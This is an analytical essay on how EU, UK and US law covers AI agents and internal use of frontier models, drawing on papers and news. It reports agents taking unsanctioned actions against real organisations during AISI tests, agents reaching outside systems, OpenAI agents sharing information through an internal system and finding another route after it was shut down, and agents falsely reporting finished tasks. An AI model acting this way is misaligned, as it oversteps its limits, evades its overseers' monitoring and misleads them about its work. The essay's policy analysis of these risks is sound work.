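The third case is the hardest because there is no date on which the product changed. The Commission's guide to product rules has a test for software updates, based on whether the update unexpectedly changed what the product does, whether it increased the danger, and whether the changed product then reached the market or went into use. Unlike an update, a habit that builds up in an agent's memory has no version number or release date.

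Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider may not sell a high-risk agent in the EU if it cannot detect and trace such drift, because it cannot then show that the agent still meets the requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues regard the same problem as evidence that the law doesn't fit. The difference matters to a company's lawyers, who would have room to argue over a badly fitting law but not over a ban. The stricter reading is closer to the text, which requires the provider to show conformity. But Nannini and colleagues were wrong to describe it in April 2026 as the current legal position, because the high-risk requirements had not started to apply then and still have not.

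### Seven companies and one incident report

At least seven companies had a part in the bookshop's accident: the bookshop, the assistant's maker, the developer of its model, the migration company, the maker of its agent, the developer of that agent's model, and the firm that hosted the database. None of them had all the relevant information. The bookshop knew that the orders mattered but not that the agent would delete them. The developer of the agent's model may have known how often the model made mistakes of this kind, but it had never heard of the bookshop. Scholars call this the "many-hands problem."

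The AI Act tries to solve this by requiring model developers to give the companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a developer might offer only general caveats, and the Act gives its customers few ways to demand more. Companies that supply an agent's tools, such as the firm that hosted the database, mostly fall outside the Act's categories. The makers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their suppliers, but they cannot sign one in advance with a supplier that their agent finds only while it is running.

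Osmond and Jego (2026) go further in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of official definitions of agents, and argue that the division between provider and deployer collapses. Their example is a business that takes a free model, runs it in a loop so that it can act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. This is one of the easier cases, because a business that builds a system and puts it into service for its own use is the provider under the Act. The bookshop is harder to classify because it built nothing and only connected some accounts.

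Enforcement is split too. The AI Office in Brussels supervises both the assistant and its model if the same company developed them. Otherwise, a national authority supervises the assistant. The publisher might therefore have to complain about the first agent in one country and the second in another.

Providers of high-risk systems, and of models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty depends on a causal link between the AI and the harm, which is hard to establish when a model, several tools and a customer's settings all contributed. For high-risk systems the legal standard is lower than they imply, since a "reasonable likelihood" of a link is enough, but somebody still has to find evidence of that link. The assistant's records would show that it sent a password, but finding out what happened next would require the migration company's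 records.

An agent's account may also be false. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. An investigator would therefore need records from the computers themselves. Even after a thorough investigation, the provider of a high-risk system has no specific duty to send the results to the authorities, although the code of practice is stricter for model developers.

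### The duties that already apply

Agents are still regulated. Nannini and colleagues sort them into nine types, such as coding agents and personal assistants, and list the EU laws that each type is likely to trigger. Most of these agents have the same basic design, a language model connected to tools, so a provider can learn little from the design about which laws apply. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to list everything their agent can do to the outside world, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the bookshop's assistant, part of the list might look like this.

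| What the assistant does | EU law | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the shop's email | GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive | Have a lawful basis, and respect the confidentiality of messages |
| Writes to a customer | AI Act, Article 50 | Make clear that the customer is dealing with AI |
| Runs as installed software with a network connection | Cyber Resilience Act | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours, and from December 2027 meet security requirements |
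| Ranks job applicants | AI Act and GDPR | Go through the product safety procedure from December 2027, and respect the limits on automated decisions |
| Handles claims for an insurer | Digital Operational Resilience Act | Accept contract terms on security and incidents |

The method is useful because a provider can apply it without settling what an agent is, and because it identifies duties that a company might easily miss. But it covers only existing laws, and a long list of them can suggest more protection than they provide. In the bookshop's case, most of the duties protect customers, job applicants or network security, and none clearly required anyone to check the second agent before giving it a password.

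Nannini and colleagues describe a safeguard that would probably have worked. They argue that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may override it, so the restriction has to be in the software around the model. For example, an assistant that summarizes email should have a connection that can read messages but has no function for sending or deleting them. The bookshop's assistant could likewise have been built without access to administrator passwords. However, they derive this requirement from an article of the AI Act that applies only to high-risk systems.

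Nannini and colleagues disagree most clearly with Gardhouse and colleagues about whether people can supervise agents at all. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act relies on a naive assumption that a person can follow an agent's behavior as it happens and halt or reverse it. Nannini and colleagues treat this as an engineering problem. Software could hold back an irreversible action until somebody approved it, while the agent continued any work that didn't depend on that action.

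Holding back one email containing a password would have delayed the bookshop by a few minutes and saved it €40,000. But the software would have had to recognize that sending the email was irreversible, and sending a contractor a password usually does no harm. If an assistant asks for approval 60 times a day, its owner will soon approve everything. The engineering solution works well for obviously dangerous actions, such as large payments, but much less well for routine ones that turn out badly.

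The two papers agree on the hardest gaps. Both find that the Act does not adequately address tools an agent discovers while it is running or harm that results from several agents working together, and the bookshop's loss involved both problems.

### What officials have said about agents

No major statute or treaty has a widely adopted definition of an AI agent, according to Osmond and Jego, who compare 11 official and other frameworks. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. Under that definition, the bookshop's assistant might have become agentic only when it brought in other agents. The UK's data protection regulator applies the term to any system that combines language models with tools in order to "plan, reason, take actions and learn." Osmond and Jego consider such differences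 a fundamental failure of regulation, which seems exaggerated for the EU because the AI Act's definition of an AI system already includes nearly all agents.

The lack of guidance on agents is a bigger problem than the lack of a definition. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the AI Office still called its views on agents "only preliminary." The Office had said that the Act's bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities were "particularly relevant" to agents, but had not explained when an agent's drift becomes a substantial modification. The draft guidelines on high-risk status followed in May. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by September the EU maintained that its rules already gave regulators the tools they needed, while legal experts questioned how far regulators' powers reach.

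European standards writers have made some progress. Their cybersecurity draft covers agents' permissions, with the example of an email agent that only needs to read messages. Their work on oversight must address the possibility that training has rewarded a model for avoiding supervision. But Nannini and colleagues find that the drafts of early 2026 do not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between sessions, or tools that agents find for themselves. If these gaps remain, a company that follows the finished standards will get a presumption of conformity even though the standards do not address the most distinctive features of its product.

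Other standards bodies have been cautious. ETSI, which writes European telecommunications standards, excluded browsers with built-in agents from its draft standard on browser security because it thought the technology was too new to standardize. ISO is revising its AI vocabulary and is expected to define agents. In the United States, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, after seeking public comment on topics including how to identify agents. Singapore has gone furthest, with a national governance framework specifically for agents, but the framework's main ideas, limiting risks in advance and keeping people accountable, are very general.

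### Identifiers, logs, supervision and agency law

Most proposals for closing these gaps again borrow from older law, this time from fields where someone acts on another's behalf or a machine acts very fast.

*Identifiers.* An agent could carry an identifier that names the company responsible for it. Securities law has a close precedent in the EU, where trading venues have had to be able to tell since 2018 which orders came from an algorithm, which algorithm it was, and who was behind it. With a similar identifier, the publisher would have known whom to sue. The code of practice mentions methods of identifying AI systems among its possible safeguards but, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, does not require them. An exchange can reject an order that lacks the right identifier, but anybody can send an email without one. Identifiers would therefore work best where a gatekeeper, such as a bank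 or a large cloud company, can turn unmarked agents away.

Activity logs are modeled on the flight recorder, which investigators can trust partly because the pilots don't write it. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep logs. For agents, Nannini and colleagues want records of each tool the agent used, what data it retrieved, why it chose each action and what resulted. They say that none of the popular software for building agents produces a good enough trail. Logs this detailed would contain many private messages, so the GDPR would limit how much a company could keep and for how long. The logs would also help only after an accident.

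*Continuous supervision.* Gardhouse and colleagues would rely less on reports that companies write before release and more on continuous monitoring of how agents behave, with the information pooled in the AI Office or a similar body. Algorithmic trading is again the nearest precedent. EU firms that trade by algorithm must monitor orders in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Cancelling works for an order that nobody has filled yet, but it would not have helped in the case of the publisher's database.

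It is also unclear who would monitor these agents. The AI Office is understaffed, and according to Gardhouse and colleagues, it pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and much more at AI companies. An office this small cannot monitor millions of AI office assistants, but it might be able to check that the companies selling them do so.

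Companies have so far voluntarily disclosed little about the safety of their AI agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products that Nannini and colleagues cite, found that fewer than a fifth of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than a tenth reported external safety evaluations.

*Agency law* has for centuries governed people who act on behalf of others. If an employee appears to have authority to place an order, the employer usually has to pay for it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, extends part of this idea to software by allowing two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The bookshop gave its assistant a mailbox and a means of payment, so it would struggle to get out of the €900 deal in most of the United States.

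It is harder to say who is liable for the deleted database. An employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work but not for an independent contractor's. If the migration company was a contractor, the publisher would have to sue that company, which may have no assets except a website and a subscription to another company's model. If a court instead treated the second agent as a temporary employee of the bookshop, the bookshop would be liable.

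Agency law also relies on duties and incentives that software lacks. A human agent owes a duty of loyalty, can be sued for breaching it, and usually wants to keep the job. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so the law can influence its behavior only through the companies that make and use it. That might be enough in many cases. For example, a bookshop that expects to pay for whatever its AI assistant agrees to has a good reason not to give it the administrator's password.

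## Loss of control, and AI used only inside the company that made it

The bookshop could have switched off its assistant at any time, but nobody was watching. The same thing happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), even though this government body employs people to watch the frontier models it tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that its staff gave to agents on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet.

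Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used in 35. About one in five Mythos runs went out of bounds, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would happen again, because some agents built on what an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI had deliberately made the tests permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. Nobody sells the models in this form. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and investigators have found no harm from the agents' actions. The most serious attempt, against a public software project, failed because a human reviewer refused to approve malicious code.

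The institute thinks the agents went out of bounds mainly because they were trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

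The activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that AISI disabled access to the models for all users later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) dates the public disclosure to August 4.

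Experts disagree about how alarming this was. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, warning that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied, in effect, that developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent such behavior and still cannot. Mitchell's point is useful to lawyers, since the law can only punish people and companies. But it does not explain why the agents targeted strangers when they could have solved the challenge within the rules. On Apollo's scale, the incident was a deviation, because AISI could stop the agents as soon as it noticed them.

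### Six questions about the July tests

Britain has no frontier AI statute, and the European and American laws were not written to cover a British government laboratory. Suppose instead that a developer with offices in the EU and California had run the same tests on its own unreleased model.

Product safety law applies once somebody has sold a system or put it into service, and here nobody has done either. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes testing before that point. The Act still covers testing "in real world conditions," but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not seem to fit an agent that attacks strangers during a simulated exercise.

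Data protection law fits this case better because the agents collected information about real people. The developer would be a controller as soon as the agents' files contained a person's name. The agents also posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub, which confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service. But platform law would put the duty on GitHub rather than on the developer.

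Approval on the model of medicines law would come too late to govern tests like these, since a regulator would rely on them for evidence. It would also have come too early for the models AISI used, because the US government had cleared both for release by July 8, but not in versions with their filters off. The useful part of medicines law is an earlier step, in which a drug company submits its plan for a trial before anyone takes the drug. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the FDA therefore sees what a company is doing while the risks are least understood.

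The frontier laws come closest to covering this case, because they apply to the model itself. The EU's code of practice would have the developer consider loss of control during development, and the state laws would require the developer to follow its own safety framework. But the developer would probably have nothing to report in California, New York or Illinois, because nobody was injured and the agents deceived outsiders rather than their developer.

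| Regime | Object | Starting event | Who bears the duty | Harm that counts | When control applies | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | The AI system | None yet | Nobody yet | Danger to health, safety or rights | From sale or first use | Nothing yet |
| Data protection | Information about real people | Collecting it | The developer | Misuse of that information | From the first name | Order a stop, or fine |
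| Platform law | What the agents posted | Learning that it is illegal | GitHub | Illegal content | After posting | Order its removal |
| Drug-style approval | The model | Application to sell | The developer | Harm to users and others | After the tests, unless the trial plan needs consent | Refuse approval |
| EU general-purpose chapter | The model | Disputed | The developer | Serious harm, including some security breaches | From development, under the code | Demand information, restrict the model |
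| State frontier laws | The model | Training it | The developer | Catastrophe, injury, or deceiving the developer | All the time, under the developer's framework | Sue if the developer broke its framework |

Of the four older regimes, only data protection law clearly gives the developer duties when the agents act. But it would be an odd law to rely on here, because if the reviewer had approved the malicious code, most of the victims would have been the project's users, and the agents had collected no data about them.

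### Incidents at the developers

AISI's tests were the best documented of several similar incidents in 2026, most of which involved developers testing their own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to Scientific American, OpenAI researchers later said that the agents had been sharing information with one another through an internal company system for weeks, and found another way after the company shut that system down. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that staff had noticed unusual communications in May but let training continue.

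Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that a recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. Meta disclosed that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet, and the model exploited a flaw at another company. According to Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), another internal OpenAI model got limited internet access in September through a badly configured network, and the company paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

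Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping these cases together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its agents on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American.

In every case, the agents were also working for the people studying or developing them, and none of the harm or attempted harm depended on a sale.

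### Why sale is the wrong starting event

Unlike a prototype toaster, an unreleased AI model may leave the company on its own and may help to design the next model. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI writes about 90 percent of the company's code, and another that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude."

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and never sells it. Its engineers use the model until June to write training code and choose data for a successor, which the company then sells. If the first model tends to hide its mistakes, the successor may end up with both that tendency and some of the mistakes. A law that applies only to models that are sold would never cover the first model. It would require the company to examine the successor in June, when it may be hard to find out what the first model did in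 February.

Models used internally may also be more dangerous than the ones on sale. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because employees seem less likely than strangers to abuse them. Employees can also give a model permissions that no customer would get, such as changing the company's code or starting a training run. Internal models are often more capable, too. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's finding from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. At the recent pace of progress, a model two months ahead can finish tasks nearly 50% longer, and a model six months ahead can finish tasks three times as long.

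Customers, researchers and journalists report faults in released models. If a company uses a model only internally and hasn't disclosed that it exists, people outside can't report its faults unless it attacks them.

Kwon and Casper trace these problems to assumptions that lawmakers inherited from product regulation: that development ends before use begins, that the risk comes from outside users, and that duties should start at market entry. They find that even laws that mention internal use have gaps. California and New York, for example, call for a review of safeguards when a model is used "extensively" in-house, but never define the word. Developers' regular summaries need not include the underlying test data, and no rule sets how much a model must change before the company has to update a summary. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have had officials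 test for "scheming behavior" and loss of control, but it could have been enforced only against models that companies had released.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies to a model that its developer uses only in-house. Pistillo examines both sides and thinks the Act often could apply. The strongest argument has four steps.

1. A developer connects its unreleased model to tools, such as the company's code and computers. The result is an AI system under Article 3(1).
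2. The developer's staff in Europe start using it. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union," and Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that do this.
3. Recital 97, a paragraph of the preamble, deals with a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. The model "should be considered to be placed on the market."
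4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although nobody outside the company has used the model.

Two other provisions might apply to a developer. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their authority, which could include the developer's own European office. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies if a system's output is used in the EU, so it might apply when a company uses a model in California to do research and sends the results to its engineers in Dublin.

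Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that in-house use in a business counts as "placing on the market" under Articles 3(9) and 3(10). The European Commission's guidelines partly support this reading, since they list a model used for internal processes as an example. But this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave hardly any difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

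The opposing reading is based on Article 2(1)(a), which mentions putting *systems* into service, but for *models* mentions only placing them on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Huxiu calls this exclusion fatal because the models that got out of control in the summer were the kind it leaves out.

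Recital 97 can be cited by both sides. Another sentence in it says that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption would cover a model that schedules the company's meetings, but probably not one that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot, since the company could hardly provide the chatbot without it. Pistillo mentions this sentence only in a footnote, but it may settle more cases than anything in the four steps. Recitals are part of a law's preamble, however, and the EU's Court of Justice uses them to interpret the law's articles but does not let them override the articles.

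The scope of the Act's research exemption is also unclear. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, while Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research differently, but the Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo looks for an answer in the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research can include trials in a full-scale factory.

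A model can't be weighed, and Pistillo concedes that some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale. Recital 159 of the GDPR also supports a broader definition of scientific research, one that includes technological development and privately funded work. But the idea of controlled conditions could be useful. It would keep the exemption for researchers who train a small model to behave badly so that they can study it in a sealed environment, but not for a company that uses its frontier model to design its next product.

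The last obstacle is Article 2(8), which Pistillo reads as exempting only the work done before a company starts using a model, internally or externally. This seems right, but it leaves open when testing ends and use begins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which the company can call testing. If those agents had spent the same week improving OpenAI's software, the case for applying the Act would be much stronger, even though the harm to Hugging Face would be no greater.

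A developer could also try to avoid the question by denying its European staff access to a model. It would then only have to argue about whether sending them the model's results counts as use in the EU.

### Reports that a company may not owe

This uncertainty already affects incident reports. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the Act required even this report.

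In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems," although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

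The Commission has started questioning companies without waiting for lawyers to agree. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used," according to Bot Mutiny. These are sensible questions to ask about internal use, but a company that thinks the Act does not cover an unreleased model may refuse to answer them. The Court of Justice would then have to decide, which could take years.

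### The case against early oversight

Developers have good reasons to dislike rules that apply before a model is released. A file describing an unreleased model and how the company is training the next one would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and details of an incident might help attackers. Having to disclose problems could also discourage companies from looking for them. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR acknowledges both dangers while arguing for more openness about internal models. METR proposes sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. This deals with leaks fairly well, but companies would still have a reason not to look for problems they expect to have to report.

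Requiring review before internal use could also be a heavy burden. Unlike a public model, which has a name and a release date, an internal one may change every few days. Pistillo notes that Anthropic's staff used several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training. If a developer produced one such version a week and each needed a 30-day review, officials would always have at least four reviews in progress, and engineers could never use the latest version. The government might do something like this anyway. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the unpublished federal framework seems to limit a company's use of its own model while officials examine it.

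Lawmakers have usually exempted research on the more principled ground that scientists should not need permission to investigate something. Safety research benefits from this freedom as much as any other kind. For example, researchers sometimes train models to deceive to find out whether later training removes the behavior. If a rule had forbidden AISI to test its agents under permissive conditions, it could not have discovered what they would do. Martin is wary of rushing to legislate after every incident, and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate failures in testing.

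These arguments are much stronger against requiring approval for every internal model than against basic containment rules. Universities can choose which tuberculosis experiments to run, but they must still follow biosafety requirements. An AI rule could similarly depend on what a model can access. A sealed experiment would need no permission, but a company that gave agents internet access or control of a training run would have to monitor them as they worked. Lorica, who is generally skeptical of new AI regulation, supports requirements to secure training, monitor agents and report serious internal incidents.

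Lorica is more doubtful about a proposal that companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. This would expose millions of people to the model to find out whether a few hundred engineers should use it, and public use may reveal little about the risks of connecting the model to a developer's research tools.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Several American groups want the government at least to know how much AI research is automated. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 further recommendations. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by Brad Carson, joined other organizations in asking the Senate to require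 that models be examined before both internal and external use. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they complain that companies "have not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models.

In October, the same group proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the proposal came out while a task force under former SEC chairman Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

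ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), outlines how such disclosure might work. Developers would send the federal government a confidential quarterly report on how far they had automated their research and how people were overseeing it, with figures an auditor could check. They would report any "material change" within four business days.

Both deadlines resemble those for listed American companies, which publish accounts every quarter and generally have four business days to announce major events, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive. This borrowed timetable suits internal use better than a rule that takes effect when a product is sold, because it applies for as long as the company is operating. But agents are improving so fast that quarterly reports are only just frequent enough.

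The term "material" will be harder to borrow from securities law, where it roughly means important to a reasonable investor and courts have spent decades working out what that includes. Nobody has done this for automated research. If agents go from writing half of a company's training code to writing nearly all of it, the change seems material, but it may happen over a hundred days, with no obvious date on which to report it. Lorica similarly notes that it is unclear whether proposed pauses on self-improving AI would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline.

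Securities disclosure also works partly because investors read it and sell their shares if they dislike what they find. Under the blueprint, only the government would read the reports, and it would need other powers to act on them. Still, officials could at least ask about a model once they knew it existed.

### Recall, fines and compensation

Most remedies in the older laws apply after the harm has happened. They work well enough if somebody notices the harm, it stays within limits, and people can undo it or compensate for it with money.

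A recall requires somebody to notice the fault and to know where the product is. The owner of a faulty toaster will complain to the shop, which has records of its supplier. A model that stays in-house has no customers to complain, and AISI, whose job is to watch for this kind of behavior, took up to three days to notice it. Stopping the use of an internal model would be easier than collecting toasters, but an authority could order a developer to do so only if it knew about the model. If the model had copied itself to computers elsewhere, the developer might not know where the copies were.

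Fines also deter much less when violations are hard to detect, because a company that compares costs will multiply the fine by its chance of being caught. If officials discover one violation in ten, California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of about $100,000, which would hardly pay for one engineer to monitor the agents. A legislature can compensate by raising the fine, as the EU has done, but only to a limited extent.

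That limit is what the company can pay, and it affects compensation even more. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is *p*, the damage would be *H*, and the company is worth *W*. The most it can expect to pay in damages is then:

expected liability = *p* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*)

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, *H* is $10 trillion and *W* is $500 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the expected liability is only $50 million. A company that cared only about its liability would spend a twentieth of what the risk justifies. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It does not arise for sums that a large developer can afford to pay, such as the publisher's €40,000.

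In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). This could help victims of ordinary accidents, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance would cover damages up to the policy limit, but Lorica points out that insurers have little history from which to price such risks.

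Compensation also depends on the victim being willing to sue. Huxiu observes that Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI liable, but worked with it to repair the damage. This may have been the best outcome for both companies, but it left California's attorney general to pursue the question of who should pay for an agent's attack, and that case is still at an early stage.

Compensation cannot undo some harms. A court can make a developer pay for a stolen customer list, but the thief will still know what is on it, and no payment can bring back people who have died. If nobody can regain control of a system, there may also be no working court to order the payment. The measures AISI adopted after July all apply before harm is done: tighter limits on internet access, tests whose instructions somebody has checked, and monitoring that can block an action while the agent is still attempting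 it.

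## The argument that existing law is good enough

Some experts think existing law can handle most of what AI will do, even though the gaps around agents and internal use seem like a good reason to write new law. The case against relying on rules made for earlier technologies depends on four premises.

1. Lawmakers write rules around the harms of the technology in front of them.
2. Frontier AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that matter legally.
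3. Rules borrowed from those technologies therefore miss its worst risks.
4. Rules written afresh for frontier AI would do better.

All four have serious critics. Someone can also accept the first three and still prefer existing law, because a new law might not fill the gaps well.

### Laws that are not about any technology

Much existing law, unlike drug law, was not written in response to particular products. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether the fraudster uses a letter or an AI agent. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that many foreseeable misuses of AI, including identity fraud, are already illegal. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023) describes American regulators extending their existing powers to AI without waiting for Congress.

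Tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them, is the most general example of existing law that can apply to AI. Its main branch, negligence, requires people to take reasonable care when their activities could foreseeably hurt others. A judge can apply that duty to someone who drives a carriage, makes a toaster or deploys an AI agent.

But courts work out what "reasonable care" means one kind of accident at a time, and they have made little progress with software. CSIS cites two legal scholars who found that no court had yet treated an engineer's failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. Software companies settle many disputes through their license agreements, which don't help people who never signed one. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, not the company.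 General law therefore applies to a new technology from the first day, but courts may take decades to settle what it requires.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI is not so different from earlier technologies comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change society slowly, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

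"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes how fast AI methods improve from how fast useful applications are developed and how fast people adopt them. A developer can improve a model in a month, but a hospital may need years to learn whether to trust it. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners had to redesign their factories first. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

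Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power given to AI systems instead of relying on training to give them good values. They recommend familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic circuit breakers. They expect companies to adopt these mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and regulation to cover what business incentives don't. For example, Waymo, a cautious self-driving company, has outlasted its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its license.

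In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the economy but thought the risks might justify extraordinary government action. They replied that month, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), that their view of misuse had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganizing a company. Their view depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares.

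The economic claim has held up fairly well, since in May 2026 growth was still about average and American unemployment was below 5 percent. *At a Glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August on why agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research," though that essay draws on only two case studies.

Their prediction about forecasting is easier to test. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be and good forecasters are already close to that limit. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed teams of good forecasters and kept doing so, that would count against the theory.

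The claim that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it matters more to lawyers. The summer's incidents count against it, because OpenAI was only testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Market forces did not prevent the attack, perhaps because a company has no customers to lose over a model it uses only internally. However, the incidents partly support the claim about familiar methods, because the failure they had in common was a lack of monitoring.

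*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that gradual effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. Likewise, an agent that has no fixed purpose and finds new tools while it runs fits poorly into product law, even if it takes 40 years to change the economy. Slow adoption also does little to reduce the risks of internal use, because a developer can start using its own model as soon as it works.

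Calling AI normal is also not an argument against regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear, as they did after automated trading contributed to a stock market crash in 2010. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

### Suing over a new kind of harm

Negligence law may cover the worst risks even if borrowed statutes miss them. Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence does not depend on a sale, so it can cover models that a developer uses only in-house, gives away, or guards so badly that thieves steal them. Product liability, including the design-defect claims that families have brought against chatbot companies, would be hard to apply in any of these cases. Hugging Face could in principle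 have sued OpenAI for negligence, although nobody had sold the agents that attacked it. A 2025 California law also stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Negligence law can even give voluntary standards some legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge care by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. A developer that skips a precaution in its industry's published standards presumably makes it easier for a plaintiff to prove negligence.

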